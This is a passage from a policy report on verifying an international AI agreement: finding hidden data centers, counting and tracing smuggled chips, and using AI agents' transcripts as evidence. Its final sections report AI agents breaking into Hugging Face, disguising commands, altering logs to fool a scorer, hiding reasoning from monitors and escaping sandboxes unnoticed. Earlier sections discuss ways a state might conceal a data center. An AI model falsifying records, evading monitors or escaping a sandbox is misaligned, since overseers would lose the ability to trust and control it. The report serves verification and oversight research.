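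Governments have also relied on one source and been badly wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, including mobile production units. Smithson recounts that a presidential commission later traced the claim about mobile units to a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible evidence that the units existed. A British dossier's 2002 claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes also rested on one uncorroborated source.

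The opposite mistake is to ignore a good witness. Serguei Popov, a Soviet scientist who had engineered pathogens for weapons, said that American intelligence officials didn't question him until eight years after he reached the United States. Even then, they mostly asked whether expertise might spread from four former institutes, and hardly asked about his own work.

### Discovery and the speed of AI projects

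Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so a site hidden for three years, as Fordow was, would go undetected through between one and six such changes. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, work that needs a cluster of 10,000 H100s today would need about 370 in three years and 14 in six, the time al-Kibar stayed hidden. Fourteen is fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft agreement allows outside monitored sites. The threefold rate may not last six years, and a secret project would benefit only from advances it made itself or learned about from others.

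The training itself takes even less time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three days, and at the historical rate of 0.14 discoveries a year, the chance of finding the project in that time is about 0.1%. A 10^26 FLOP run on the same chips would take roughly 290 days, and the chance would still be only 11%. Inspectors would have to find most projects earlier, while the state was buying chips and preparing the site. To have a 90% chance of finding a project within a year of its start, they would need a rate of 2.3 discoveries a year, about 16 times the historical rate.

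The historical detection rate is more reassuring if secret projects progress slowly. In its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10%. The group estimates that such a project would take more than a decade to become dangerous. Over a decade, a rate of 0.14 would expose about 76% of programs, and a rate of 0.08 about 57%. Neither rate alone would bring the risk below 10%, so the estimate depends on monitoring being better than in the past, or on many undetected projects being too slow to matter. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten write that inspectors could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden site even as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents,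 though hiding one would be difficult.

Years could also pass between suspicion and proof. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission, and nineteen between the photographs of al-Kibar and inspectors seeing its fuel. An AI agreement should therefore specify what evidence, short of proof, entitles inspectors to an immediate visit. The parties could require two different kinds of evidence, such as an insider's account and a matching purchase record, or a shortfall in the chip count and an unexplained electrical load. Under that rule, inspectors could visit without waiting for a confession, but not on the word of an uncorroborated defector like Curveball.

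## Are data centers easier to find than weapons plants?

Somebody would probably notice a large data center's unexplained electrical load, because the site draws hundreds of times as much power as a small enrichment plant and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Smaller data centers are harder to detect this way, and most of the advantage over enrichment plants is gone below about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run 10,000 H100s. To find these smaller sites, inspectors would have to count chips, but hundreds of thousands of the world's AI chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

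### Power and heat

An enrichment plant needs surprisingly little electricity. By standard industry figures, good modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the usual measure of enrichment effort, and one weapon's worth of uranium takes about 5,000 units. Older machines use more. But suppose a plant used 250 kilowatt-hours a unit and made one weapon's worth a year, which has 8,760 hours:

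5,000 × 250 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 143 kilowatts

A large supermarket can draw more than about 140 kilowatts, which is what 140 H100s would use by the rule of thumb of one kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten apply.

The same rule gives 100 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which is a low estimate. Scher and Thiergart's figure was about 130 megawatts, and published estimates differ partly because they include different equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads at peak load. If the 130 megawatts covers only the servers, all the computing equipment would need about 148 megawatts and the whole site about 180 to 210, more than a thousand times the power of the enrichment plant.

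Syria's reactor at Al-Kibar is a closer match for a data center. The similar reactor at Yongbyon gives off roughly 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as 20,000 H100s. Syria put part of Al-Kibar's cooling system underground, and American analysts saw no sign of a cooling system until the river pipes appeared in 2007. A state willing to do the same engineering could hide the heat of a medium-sized data center from analysts who check satellite images for rooftop fans. It might also put the chips underwater, where the sea would cool them, although nobody has shown that this works for the largest training runs.

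So the physics favors the inspectors, but only against a state that builds big and cools its chips in the usual way.

### What a satellite can pick out

Commercial AI data centers have a recognizable look. Epoch AI identifies them by the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as large, but it has trucks and loading bays along its sides.

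Cooling equipment is the most revealing feature of a data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, yet it usually has cooling towers or large chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to be worth investigating.

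A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. The chillers are long boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents would need only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their practical evidence from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

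The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many sites were in the sample. If Clymer's program found 20 large sites out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, the upper limit would be about 3%. None of the sites it missed was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program may start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt line rests on a single piece of open research.

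False alarms are the other problem. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to consider, and software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts would have to rule out a thousand buildings after each search. They could do that with closer pictures or other intelligence, but it would take time, and they couldn't ask to inspect every one.

Electricity records could narrow the list, because data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls after hours. But many industrial sites have flat demand too. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, as well as smelters, chemical plants and paper mills that run around the clock. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors would also need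 the electric company's cooperation to see the records, and a state could avoid leaving any by generating its own power.

Other methods help mainly once inspectors suspect a particular site. Instruments can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby, and builders can dampen the vibration. Intercepting network traffic is less promising because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and a state can completely disconnect that network from the outside.

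All of these limits apply to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. The best disguise would probably be another energy-intensive business. At an aluminum smelter with a power contract of several hundred megawatts, an extra 10 megawatts and a few more cooling units would hardly stand out. The smelter would provide a cover purpose, and unlike the pesticide line at Omutninsk, it wouldn't have to share equipment with the forbidden work.

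### What public searches have found

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers is the best public test of how much outsiders can find. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15%. If the two figures measure the same thing, a small group using mostly public sources tripled its coverage within months.

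The 46% figure does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centers, mainly in the United States, and has not tried to catalog everything. On the other hand, the owners of these sites were hardly hiding them. Epoch AI usually hears of a data center from a company announcement, a news story or another database, then looks for its exact location in satellite pictures, building permits and company documents.

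The discovery of an Amazon site in Mississippi is typical. A newspaper had reported that some Amazon data centers were in Madison County. Researchers searched pictures of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. American analysts found al-Kibar in much the same way, but Syria had disguised that building's resemblance to the North Korean one it was modeled on.

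The researchers found some data centers by accident, including new Amazon and Microsoft ones they came across while looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio. Air-quality permits are also useful, because American authorities regulate the fumes from diesel backup generators, but a government building a secret site would not publish a permit for it.

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it can estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google data center in Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. According to its own analysis, 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

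That margin is small enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 10-megawatt one, but too large to check a declaration closely. If a state declared 100 megawatts of computing equipment and installed 120, the pictures would still be consistent with the declaration, and the extra 20 megawatts could power well over 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would need meters inside the fence to detect a discrepancy of that size.

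The method does not work on some buildings. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but a state that wanted to hide a data center would accept some inefficiency.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in more detail, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the images sometimes contradicted companies' announcements about construction. The study argues that satellites can therefore provide an independent check on declarations, and that an AI agreement could use them alongside other methods. It draws on Epoch AI's project, to which its author contributed, so it is not really separate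 confirmation that the method works.

The study acknowledges that some sites and equipment are hard to spot. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. In hot countries the substation may be indoors too, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations often are. An analyst trained on American data centers could therefore miss a foreign one, much as American analysts misjudged the Aral Sea test site.

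Money is a smaller obstacle. According to the study, commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. The major powers also have their own satellites, though they may lack a routine for using them this way. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another state's cooperation.

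### Counting the chips

Inspectors could try to account for AI chips as UNSCOM did for Iraq's imported missiles. The best public attempt at such a material balance, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data, starts with 20.2 million chips produced worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.1 million of the remaining chips are in China, and the data don't identify their owners. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

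The unit needs checking before a treaty relies on these numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but their figure of 20.2 million is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a similar total of 22 million. The number of physical chips must be smaller, because each newer chip counts as more than one H100. Judging by the smuggling study's conversions, one Nvidia B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

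A 1% error in the total is therefore about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 80,000 chips if they are all B200s. An inspector who counted each B200 as one H100 would miss more than half of the chips' computing power. The agreement should require a count of physical chips by model and serial number, and convert them to H100-equivalents only afterwards.

Inspectors are unlikely to get the share of missing chips much below 1%. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of 819 missiles, which is about the best any inspectorate has done against an unwilling state, and the two missing missiles were a minor threat. If the same proportion of 20.2 million H100-equivalents went missing, that would be about 49,000, enough for a substantial AI project. At the efficiency assumed in the introduction, they could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about 14 hours.

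Some of the gap will always have innocent causes, because factories discard faulty chips, sellers replace broken ones, and bankrupt companies sell their servers secondhand. A gap of the same percentage will also mean more chips each year as the world's stock grows. Plan A assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a 1% gap would be 2 million.

Growth in the number of chips does help inspectors in one way, because if they tracked every new chip, the untracked ones would become a smaller share of the total each year. A million missing H100-equivalents is 5% of 20 million but only 0.5% of 200 million. That is reassuring if a hidden project is dangerous because of its size relative to everyone else's, but not if it is dangerous because of what it can do on its own.

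Inspectors want to know where chips are and who is using them, as well as who owns them. Researchers can often trace a chip to a company through sales records without learning which building it is in. Even when Epoch AI has located a data center, it often can't tell who is renting the chips.

### What smuggling shows about the count

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway, which gives some idea of how many chips a determined buyer can remove from the records.

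Epoch AI estimates that China obtained 660,000 H100-equivalents this way by the end of 2025, about a third of all its AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. American records would place these chips in the wrong country. The chips aren't hidden compute as this report uses the term, since no agreement requires anyone to declare them, and many of them presumably run ordinary commercial services.

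One case closely resembles UNSCOM's discovery of the missing growth medium. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia cataloged the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for. As in Iraq, the gap doesn't show where the missing items went, so Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

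The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to brokers, who sent them to China. According to the indictment, the buyer didn't have enough space or equipment to use the servers it ordered. An inspector could have noticed this by comparing the buyer's orders with the electrical capacity of its buildings, long before anyone proved where the servers ended up.

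Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have left the legal market, then corrected for false claims and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and gave about 700,000.

The two medians are encouragingly close, but both depend on guesses. Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% about 2.8 million.

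Public trade records reveal far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the comparison with Epoch AI's estimate suggests they do so by a factor of a thousand or more.

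Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that American investigators had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. Such a device can show where a particular crate went, but investigators used them only on shipments they already suspected would end up in China.

The Chinese government could probably hide chips better than private smugglers can. China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips, according to *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026), an article in the Romanian outlet HotNews that relays an English-language report. If that is right, the people who would organize a covert project already have experience with the supply routes.

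Nvidia now accepts that there is a smuggling problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in early December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers that contain Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026).

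*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the testimony, values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents. This is close to Epoch AI's median, though the two figures may share some evidence.

Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under an agreement, because inspectors would have some advantages that customs officers lack. Buyers of smuggled chips have had an open market, since reselling the chips is legal inside China and reporters found dozens of dealers offering them. If chips were tracked from the factory onward, a front company that took delivery of thousands of servers would have to show where it had installed them. Epoch AI also points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop,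 because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That would help inspectors work out how many chips are missing, but it would help less if the chips had already been used to complete a forbidden training run.

However, the known cases were mostly discovered because smugglers needed customers, brokers and bank transfers. A state supplying its own secret project needs fewer of these. Much of the evidence also came from American courts and a company's own records, and neither source would cover chips that China made itself.

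An agreement would need a way to bring smuggled chips into the count. Their owners currently have good reason to conceal them, and a government that declared them would be admitting that its companies had broken American law. The United States could promise not to prosecute over chips declared by a certain date. That would reward some smugglers, but inspectors would get serial numbers for chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s, and any undeclared chips found after the deadline would be much harder to explain away.

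### How large a project could China hide under Plan A?

In a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. Assuming that both governments act competently, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, that range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Critics discussing the plan have used a median of 1.5 million, which does not account for the chance of discovery. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000.

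The paper argues that a project of this size would lose the race anyway. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so the open projects would have some 200 times as much computing power as a secret one with 500,000. This is the main reason for the paper's estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. The paper is less precise about the chance of detection alone, which it considers very likely for a project this large. It predicts great confidence by 2040 that no such project exists, but that depends on better technology, such as dependable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data.

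Half a million H100-equivalents would draw roughly 500 megawatts at one kilowatt each, or somewhat less with newer chips. A state could not expect to hide that in one building, but it could split the chips among 50 sites of 10 megawatts, each near the limit of what satellites reliably find. More sites would also mean more chances of a mistake. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^50). If each had a 1% chance, they would have a 39% chance. Each site would hold only 2% of the hidden chips, so finding one would leave most of them undiscovered.

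Critics have attacked the estimates from both directions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the 10% figure measures the wrong thing, because China might consider the deal a success just for slowing the United States down. A covert project would then be worth trying even if it was unlikely to win. This is a fair objection to the claim that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, although getting caught would also hurt China and could end the deal that was slowing the United States.

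Another critic objects to judging the project by its share of the world total. By one estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, similar to one H100. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents might then have enough hardware to simulate a great many fast-thinking researchers. This assumes software as efficient as the brain, which nobody has shown to be possible. But even without such software, a project far behind the leaders can still produce a very capable model for espionage or weapons research. At the efficiency assumed in the introduction, 500,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under six days.

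Ideas are harder to control than chips. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would require companies to make all their AI research public. Critics point out that a covert project would also get any new method immediately. *AI 2040* replies that this is why the plan slows the search for better algorithms and lets progress come mainly from more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. It adds that some advances don't transfer easily, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware. This reply is reasonable as long as the limits on algorithm research hold, but those limits are probably the hardest part of the plan to verify.

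Some critics think Plan A overstates the danger of covert projects. One puts the chance that spies would uncover such a project above 70%, and notes that AI chips may break down after about five years, so a project without new supplies would shrink. This critic would rather dismantle the chip industry than follow Plan A, because the plan would leave enormous declared clusters in place, and someone who secretly built a superior AI could use it to seize them.

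Tom Davidson raises a related concern about the declared computing power, calling it "dry tinder" that governments could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the deal broke down. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, suggests in a follow-up, *Plan A*, that someone work out a version that limits chips more than algorithms, and thinks it would be easier to enforce. That version would also leave fewer chips to count, so a 1% error would hide fewer of them, although a hidden project would be larger relative to the legal ones.

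The five-year lifetime also has a drawback for inspectors. If a fifth of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents wears out each year, operators would report 4 million as scrapped, and a state could keep some that still worked unless inspectors watched the scrapping.

### What happens as violations need fewer chips

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, work that needs 100,000 H100s today will need 10,000 in about two years. A cheating state could then do it at a site close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. The table shows how the hardware needed for the same task shrinks. The power and cooling figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last column shows how many sites of each size would fit within a 1% counting error, or 200,000 H100-equivalents.

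| H100-equivalents needed | When the task fits | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Sites that a 1% error could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Now | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 2 |
| 10,000 | In about 2 years | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 20 |
| 1,000 | In about 4 years | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 200 |
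| 100 | In about 6 years | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 2,000 |

The data center in the last row needs about as much electricity as the small enrichment plant. High power use is the main thing that makes data centers hard to hide, so by then they would be as hard for inspectors to spot as centrifuges.

The dates are rough, because nobody knows how long the threefold rate will last. Better hardware could bring them forward by fitting more computing power into the same building. Training methods that work over slow connections could also bring them forward, by letting a project spread across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which people own in huge numbers and which no chip count covers. If those cards became good enough for dangerous work, inspectors would have no realistic way to count them.

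Meanwhile, the most advanced models keep needing more computing power. The United Nations (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because AI is likely to rely on it more as systems gain wider abilities. This is consistent with the table. A secret project to overtake the leading companies would need ever larger sites and would stay fairly easy to find, while a project to reach only a fixed level, such as a model able to help design a weapon, could use smaller sites each year.

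Satellites and power records could remain useful to inspectors for a long time if an agreement bans only projects at the frontier. If it instead bans any AI system that reaches a fixed level of ability, they might provide good coverage for about two years and much poorer coverage after that.

The parties would do best to complete the first count of existing chips in those early years, while most dangerous work still needs a building that outsiders can see. If the count was 100,000 H100-equivalents short, inspectors could at least look for the large sites that might contain them. Four years later, the missing chips could be in a hundred buildings with chillers like a hotel's, and the inspectors' best leads would be old sales records and the people who installed the machines.

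## Do AI research agents leave inspectors fewer witnesses or more records?

The people who install machines can tell inspectors where the chips are. In the Soviet and Iraqi cases, outsiders also needed to know what the work was for, and they learned much of that from senior insiders such as Pasechnik and from papers such as those in Hussein Kamal's chicken house. AI research agents could replace many of the scientists who might defect, but they also write down far more of their work than scientists do. At a declared data center, inspectors would probably gain more than they lost, provided they controlled the records from the start. At an undeclared one, they would have fewer witnesses and wouldn't have the records to make up for the loss.

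### How much of the research agents do now

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work. The figure is uncertain because the company's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organizations to work inside the company and check such figures. An inspectorate would need a similar arrangement, because a state could report a false percentage to look harmless.

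Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. The company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. If output rises in proportion to staff, a project with that speedup would still need more than half its staff to keep its old pace.

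The saving in labor will probably grow. The Institute for Progress (IFP) separates software engineering from "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth trying, and finds the evidence on taste less clear. It cites a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, in about a week. A comparison with two people on one problem is weak evidence. But IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is roughly right, an agreement signed now would soon have to deal with projects that employ hardly any scientists.

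### The people a secret project would still need

People would still have to buy the chips, put up the building, connect the power, replace failed parts and guard the site. Managers would have to choose the project's goals and fund it. Most of these people wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing, just as the production workers at Omutninsk didn't know that their pesticide plant was also kept ready for war.

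AI research agents therefore mostly replace witnesses who know a project's purpose, while those who know its location remain. How much this hurts inspectors depends on the rule they are enforcing. If every large data center must be declared, an electrician who wired an undeclared one can expose the violation without knowing anything about AI. But the electrician couldn't help inspectors detect a forbidden experiment at a declared site.

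Fewer insiders should also mean fewer leaks. If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 39% with 500 insiders (1 − 0.999^500) and about 5% with 50.

The historical cases don't fit this model well. About 30,000 people at Biopreparat worked on weapons for some 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which is one senior defector in 450,000 person-years. Iraq's biological program employed about 500 people, and Kamal fled about four years after the first false declaration, which is one defector in 2,000 person-years. One defector per program is too few to establish a rate, but a difference of more than 200 times suggests that headcount matters less than how many people know enough to be useful and have a chance to leave. The Soviet Union kept that number small with closed borders, the KGB and several levels of clearance.

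Both men were also very senior. Agents will probably replace programmers and junior researchers before they replace directors, so even a project of 50 people would have somebody in Kamal's position.

But a small staff also lets the state choose only people it trusts, pay them well and watch all of them. Baker and colleagues write that the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Automation would help a cheating state on both counts, because the state would need fewer accomplices and could be choosier about their loyalty.

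Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful and expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for many kinds of rules. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on both to enforce its limits on research. But as agents take over research, those limits will lose human witnesses faster than other rules will, even though they need them most.

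Some evidence suggests that people inside AI companies would speak up. According to IFP, over 1,300 of them signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. But signing a public letter that several company leaders sympathize with is much safer than revealing a state secret, and a government would try to keep people who might speak up out of a covert project.

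An agreement could require each state to name the remaining staff who approve chip purchases or hold administrator access to the agents, and to let inspectors interview them without a government official in the room. The agreement itself should specify which jobs are covered, because a state that chose its own witnesses would send people who had rehearsed their answers, as Biopreparat did. It could also guarantee that witnesses may leave the country with close family before they answer any questions. A state might break that promise, but inspectors would at least notice if a named administrator suddenly became unavailable.

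### What agents leave behind

An agent works mostly through text. A person or another agent gives it an instruction, called a prompt. It may write out some reasoning, then issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that runs the agent can save all of this as a transcript, along with the agent's code and experimental results. A human scientist may never write down or tell anyone their reasons for trying an experiment.

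An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how much outsiders can learn from such material. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct how the effort began, how the agents divided the work and what reasons they gave for joining. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. UNSCOM had half a million pages from the farm and years of interviews, but it never got so clear an account of Iraq's concealment.

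However, OpenAI was cooperating. It set the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from what they published, but it gave them more complete transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the earlier ones. A state hiding a violation would not willingly cooperate in this way.

The agents had also falsified some of the record. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found an agent appearing to run one command while really running another. The tests were small, and the 7% excludes any falsification that nobody noticed. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents altered some logs they could reach, but that the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the original transcripts afterwards. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. If a government told its agents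 to deceive inspectors, they would presumably do it more thoroughly.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence, which made their misbehavior much easier to notice. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. But Rein also warns that investigators should treat anything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record the agent as carefully as any other critical security equipment. Inspectors have a harder problem than a company monitoring its own agents, because the operator they are checking may own those systems.

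An attested log would reveal later edits, but if an agent disguised a command when issuing it, the log would contain only the disguised version. To detect this, inspectors would need a record of what the machine actually executed, made by a separate device that neither the agent nor its operator can alter.

Inspectors would also have far too many transcripts to read, so they would have to sample. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of their analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. If one transcript in 1,000 contained forbidden work, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript. At $300 each, checking the sample would cost about $900,000, which is affordable. But the reviewer would still have to recognize the forbidden work, and the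 two governments would have to agree on whose AI reads the transcripts. Each side could bring its own model to a sealed computer at the site that releases only the transcripts the model flags.

### When agents don't write their reasoning down

An AI agent's written reasoning could help inspectors determine what its work is for, which the visitors to Biopreparat could not determine about the work there. For example, an agent might write that it is testing a training method to make the next model more capable, when the operator has declared that the aim is to cut costs.

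This kind of evidence is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its tests of new models, concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

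凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In an earlier OpenAI test with more than 13,000 tasks, leading models were poor at following instructions about their reasoning.

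The institute explicitly instructed its models to leave things out, and it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. That limitation is important for most purposes but matters much less for arms control, because an operator with something to hide could give the same instruction.

In another test, models were asked to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. A state could probably train a model to refuse less often.

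The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated sequences of actions, and AI research takes long sequences of actions. An agent that can think silently for the equivalent of 40 minutes still has to write code, run it on chips and read the results. So an operator could hide why an agent ran an experiment more easily than the fact that it ran one. This is another reason for an agreement to define violations by the type of experiment, where it can, instead of by the motive.

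Inspectors may also have trouble getting the reasoning that does exist. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, a trade publication. The Stack also reports that outside reviewers found the model's raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. The parties would need to specify that inspectors get the raw reasoning, and that a blank counts as a missing record.

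### Could inspectors interview an agent?

An agent seems like an ideal witness in some ways. Unlike a scientist, it has no family for the secret police to threaten. Inspectors could question a thousand copies separately and compare the answers, and if one approach failed, they could restart the agent from the same point and try another.

A fresh copy of a model usually has no memory of work that other copies did last month. Inspectors who wanted to question it would first have to give it the transcripts. It could then help them interpret the record but would not add to it. They would also need proof that it was the same model that had done the work. A fingerprint of the model in the attested log could provide that, if the log was accurate.

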